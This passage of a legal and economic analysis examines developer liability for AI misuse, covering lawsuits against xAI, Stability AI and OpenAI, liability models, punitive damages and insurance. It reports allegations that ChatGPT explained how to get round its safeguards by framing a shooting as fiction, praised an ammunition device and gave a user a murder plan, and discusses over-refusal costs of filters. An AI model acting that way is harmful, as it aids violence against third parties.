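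The same amendment added Stability AI as a defendant. Lieff Cabraser alleges that the company trained its open-weight models on child abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other companies then built nudify apps on them. The claim tests whether *s*, the share of harm paid, can rise above zero for a developer that gives its models away. The causal chain is long, since an app builder and a user each made their own choices between the release and the injury. The training-data allegation helps the plaintiffs partly because it concerns something Stability AI itself did before the app builder or the user was involved.

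CyberScoop reports another class action from August, in which victims of child abuse accuse xAI of training Grok on real images and videos of such abuse. That too would be wrongdoing by the developer, not misuse by a customer.

Adult women have a separate class action over sexual images that Grok made of them. In July a federal judge let them keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reported. In September a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling concerns xAI's liability. But the ruling on names could affect *s* considerably, because a woman who has to sue over fake nudes under her own name may prefer not to sue.

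A judgment against one of the users xAI is suing would not clear the company, because two defendants can both be liable for one injury. Users often have too little money to pay a judgment, which is a large part of why victims sue developers.

### Attackers who used ChatGPT

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police, and the shooter had opened another. Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

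Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims against OpenAI and Altman over the Tumbler Ridge shooting to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit in September. Its attorney general complained that OpenAI would not give the province the shooter's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

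The plaintiffs' main argument is that OpenAI knew enough to warn someone. American law does not usually require anyone to report a stranger's plans. The best-known exception is a 1976 ruling by California's supreme court that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Unlike a therapist, a chatbot company has no training in judging such threats, and it has a vast number of users, many of whom write violent fiction. If it reported every alarming conversation, police would visit many innocent people, which would harm them far more than having a chatbot wrongly refuse their requests. But OpenAI had already judged this account dangerous enough to ban, so a telephone call would have been a small additional burden.

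OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It says the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental-health care, gun laws and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This also hints at a defence on causation, since each of those might have prevented the attack. The choice of country could greatly affect *s*. Since 1978, Canada's supreme court has capped damages for pain and suffering at a sum now worth less than C$500,000, while California juries can award many times that in such a case.

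On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, excluding those about making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted all the conversations sealed. The release is due on 8 December. Corley said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a person who said she was a minor with mental health problems. The Canadian Press also cites reports in the magazine Mother Jones that the chatbot called a homemade ammunition device "super cute" and explained how to get round its safeguards by presenting a shooting as fiction. If the conversations include these responses, the plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT contributed to the attack, in addition to arguing that OpenAI failed to report it.

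The order illustrates an advantage of negligence suits. To prove carelessness, plaintiffs have to find out what the company knew and decided, and what they find often becomes public. Ramakrishnan cites studies which found that the damage litigation does to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it has to pay. A case can therefore raise *s* even if the victim eventually loses.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, because the results help the people who sue them. The ban, for example, is among the plaintiffs' best evidence, and a developer that never examined its accounts would have had nothing to report. Courts can reduce this effect by asking what a careful developer would have known, but a plaintiff will still find it easier to quote an internal warning than to prove that the developer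 should have written one.

OpenAI has a better argument, at least on what is public, in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also relies on freedom of speech, but the widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A survivor filed another suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. In another case, described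 in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" for murdering him.

Dupré (2026) found in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over deaths and other harm to consumers by September. That number is a poor measure of OpenAI's potential liability when users harm other people, because some of the suits concern users who harmed themselves. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, making many of the same claims that they had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. California's suit in November was about OpenAI's own agents.

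### If developers paid for all the harm

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model a single developer that sells an algorithm to *N* identical households. The developer chooses how novel the algorithm is. A more novel one is more useful, but its side effects are less certain and, on average, more harmful. If every household buys it, the developer chooses the novelty ℓ that maximises

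*N*²[*u*(ℓ) − *σ*²(ℓ)] − *f*(ℓ)

Here *u* measures how useful the algorithm is, *σ*² the average harm it does to each person, and *f* the cost of developing it. The developer counts only the harm that it suffers itself. A planner who cared about everybody would count the households' harm too, and would maximise

*N*²[*u*(ℓ) − (*N* + 1)*σ*²(ℓ)] − *f*(ℓ)

The developer bears a share *s* = 1/(*N* + 1) of the harm, where *N* is the number of households. With a million households, that share is about one in a million, so the developer makes the algorithm too novel. If the law makes the developer pay for the households' harm as well, its formula for choosing novelty becomes identical to the planner's, and it chooses what is best for society without a regulator telling it what that is.

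This result fails when the law limits what the developer can lose. Suppose a company worth $800 billion can release a model cautiously or recklessly. In Ramakrishnan's figures, the cautious release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and the reckless one has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. The company can lose no more than the $800 billion it has, so its expected loss is $8 billion either way. The reckless release adds $40 billion to the expected harm, but the company will choose it if doing so earns the company even $1 billion more. After a $5 trillion disaster, the victims would recover at most 16% of their losses.

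Guerreiro and colleagues find that liability works better when regulators also require developers to test each algorithm on a small group before selling it widely. If testing is cheap, this combination comes close to the best outcome even when developers' losses are limited. Requiring approval before release is not enough on its own, because developers still have a reason to create algorithms that are too risky.

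The remedy is less convincing for misuse. In the paper's model, a small test reveals the harm perfectly, but a few hundred honest testers might never have asked Grok to undress anyone, and the worst misuse may come from someone patient enough to wait for the full release.

### Does negligence work better near bankruptcy?

Ramakrishnan argues that a company that could cause more harm than its assets would cover takes more care under negligence than under strict liability, because under negligence, reasonable care can spare it from paying anything. He illustrates this with a $5 billion developer that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The first three columns below give his figures, and the others follow from them.

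| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's cost if a court accepts the measures as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
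| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic measures, which cost it least. The public would be much better off with the comprehensive measures, which cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm.

A negligence rule encourages the developer to adopt the advanced measures if courts will accept them as sufficient. The developer then spends $50 million and is safe from lawsuits, whereas the basic measures and a 1% chance of ruin have an expected cost of $60 million. It needs to be at least 60% confident that a court would agree. But on these figures a court ought to require the comprehensive measures, which cost $200 million, so the developer would go back to the basic ones. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive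 to adopt even the comprehensive measures, but by his own numbers the extra incentive is only $5 million.

He points out that a company's lawyers may still matter more under a negligence rule, because they can tell its leaders that following the best industry practice offers some protection from bankruptcy.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge developers in advance for the risk of catastrophes they could never pay for. When a model causes a smaller injury that reveals the same danger, its developer would owe punitive damages, an amount beyond the victim's loss, to cover the part of the risk for which no one could collect compensation after a catastrophe.

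In the example of the $800 billion company, a $5 trillion disaster would leave $4.2 trillion unpaid. If releasing a model carries a 1% chance of that disaster, the expected unpaid harm is $42 billion. If the court expects such a release to cause two near misses on average, it could add $21 billion to the damages for each. A near miss might be an attack in which someone uses the model to make a pathogen that sickens ten people and then dies out. The added damages would give the developer a reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though it could not pay for one in full.

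Weil's proposal for punitive damages is the most direct answer to judgment-proof developers, but courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has not happened. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, and Weil would award them without either. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that an award more than nine times the victim's actual loss will rarely be constitutional. If the ten patients' losses came to $10 million, that guideline would allow $90 million, less than half of 1% of what the calculation requires. The proposal might survive, because the Court has sometimes let judges count the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, but legislators could not remove the limit by statute because it comes from the Constitution.

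Weil also favours strict liability because he thinks negligence courts ask only whether a developer took the available precautions. If no precaution would have helped, they could not find the developer negligent for releasing the model at all. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can and do treat the decision to sell a product as negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This disagreement matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can take few precautions after release. If Weil is right, negligence law is weakest against these developers, who also have the least control over misuse.

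### Benefits that developers do not collect

Guerreiro and colleagues' result also depends on the developer being a monopolist that charges each household exactly what the algorithm is worth to it. Such a developer collects all the benefits, so it should pay for all the harm. Real developers collect much less. A student may learn a profession from a $10 subscription, and people who never paid for a model gain from the research it speeds up. Ramakrishnan argues that a company which has to pay for all the harm while keeping only part of the benefit will restrict its model too much.

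Each month, the fraud filter prevented $180,000 of theft and blocked 49,500 honest messages. Suppose each blocked message was worth $10 to the customer, and no customers cancel because of the filter. A developer that has to pay for every theft would save $180,000 a month, less the filter's running costs, and lose no fees. Its customers would lose $495,000 a month. Full liability would therefore lead the developer to use a filter that does more harm than good.

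Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user asking for the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will refuse to answer many people who only have a headache. He adds that liability has probably driven vaccines off the market, and that research revived after Congress shielded the manufacturers.

Weil replies that governments should pay for the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and leave the liability in place. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would change the answers models give. A developer with a generous grant would still refuse to write code that one user in a thousand might misuse, because it would receive the grant whether or not it helped the other 999. To change that, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers to particular people, which no agency could administer.

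That seems right, but it is an argument against making *s* 100%, and in most of the cases so far *s* has been close to zero. The argument is also much stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others. Even if the nudification filter blocked edits worth $5 million a month to honest users, it would still prevent ten times as much harm. Ramakrishnan himself calls the view that developers should owe nothing for misuse "indefensible". He prefers negligence because it lets a court consider the benefits case by case, although he admits courts may strike the wrong balance.

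### Safe harbours and insurance

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, would replace most of this litigation with certification. In a framework he published in 2025, private bodies under government supervision would set safety standards for advanced models. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met the standards would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse.

Developers would benefit from knowing in advance how much care is enough, as platforms in Taiwan do when they verify their advertisers. Society would also avoid asking a jury to judge a filter years after engineers designed it. But *s* would fall to zero for every member. A victim of a company's careless misuse prevention would get nothing if the company had a certificate, and nobody would have to hand over documents like those in the Tumbler Ridge case. Developers could also choose among the private bodies, which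 would give each body a reason to be lenient unless the government watched it closely.

Ball's plan would be easier to defend if members had to compensate victims from a common fund. A developer could then keep its protection from unpredictable verdicts, and Guistolise would not have to bear the loss if a standard turned out to be too low.

Weil also supports compulsory insurance, which would compensate victims when a small developer couldn't afford to pay damages itself. The developer would also have to pay premiums before anything goes wrong. If an insurer lowers the yearly premium by $300,000 for a company that installs a $200,000 filter, the company will install it, whatever its managers think about the chance of a lawsuit.

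However, insurers need to estimate the risk, and a general-purpose model has more possible misuses than anyone can list. Ramakrishnan notes that, for this reason, courts have refused to hold makers of sound components strictly liable when somebody else built them into a defective product. No insurer could cover a $5 trillion disaster either. American nuclear plants have had to carry insurance since the 1950s, but Congress also capped the industry's total liability, which leaves the worst accidents partly uninsured.

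Insurance has a different limit for everyday misuse. A premium reflects what the insurer expects to pay, so if only one victim in fifty sues successfully, the insurer charges only for that victim's claim. Insurance can help her collect what a court has awarded, but it will not give the developer an incentive to prevent harm to the other 49 until they too can identify the tool and prove their claims.
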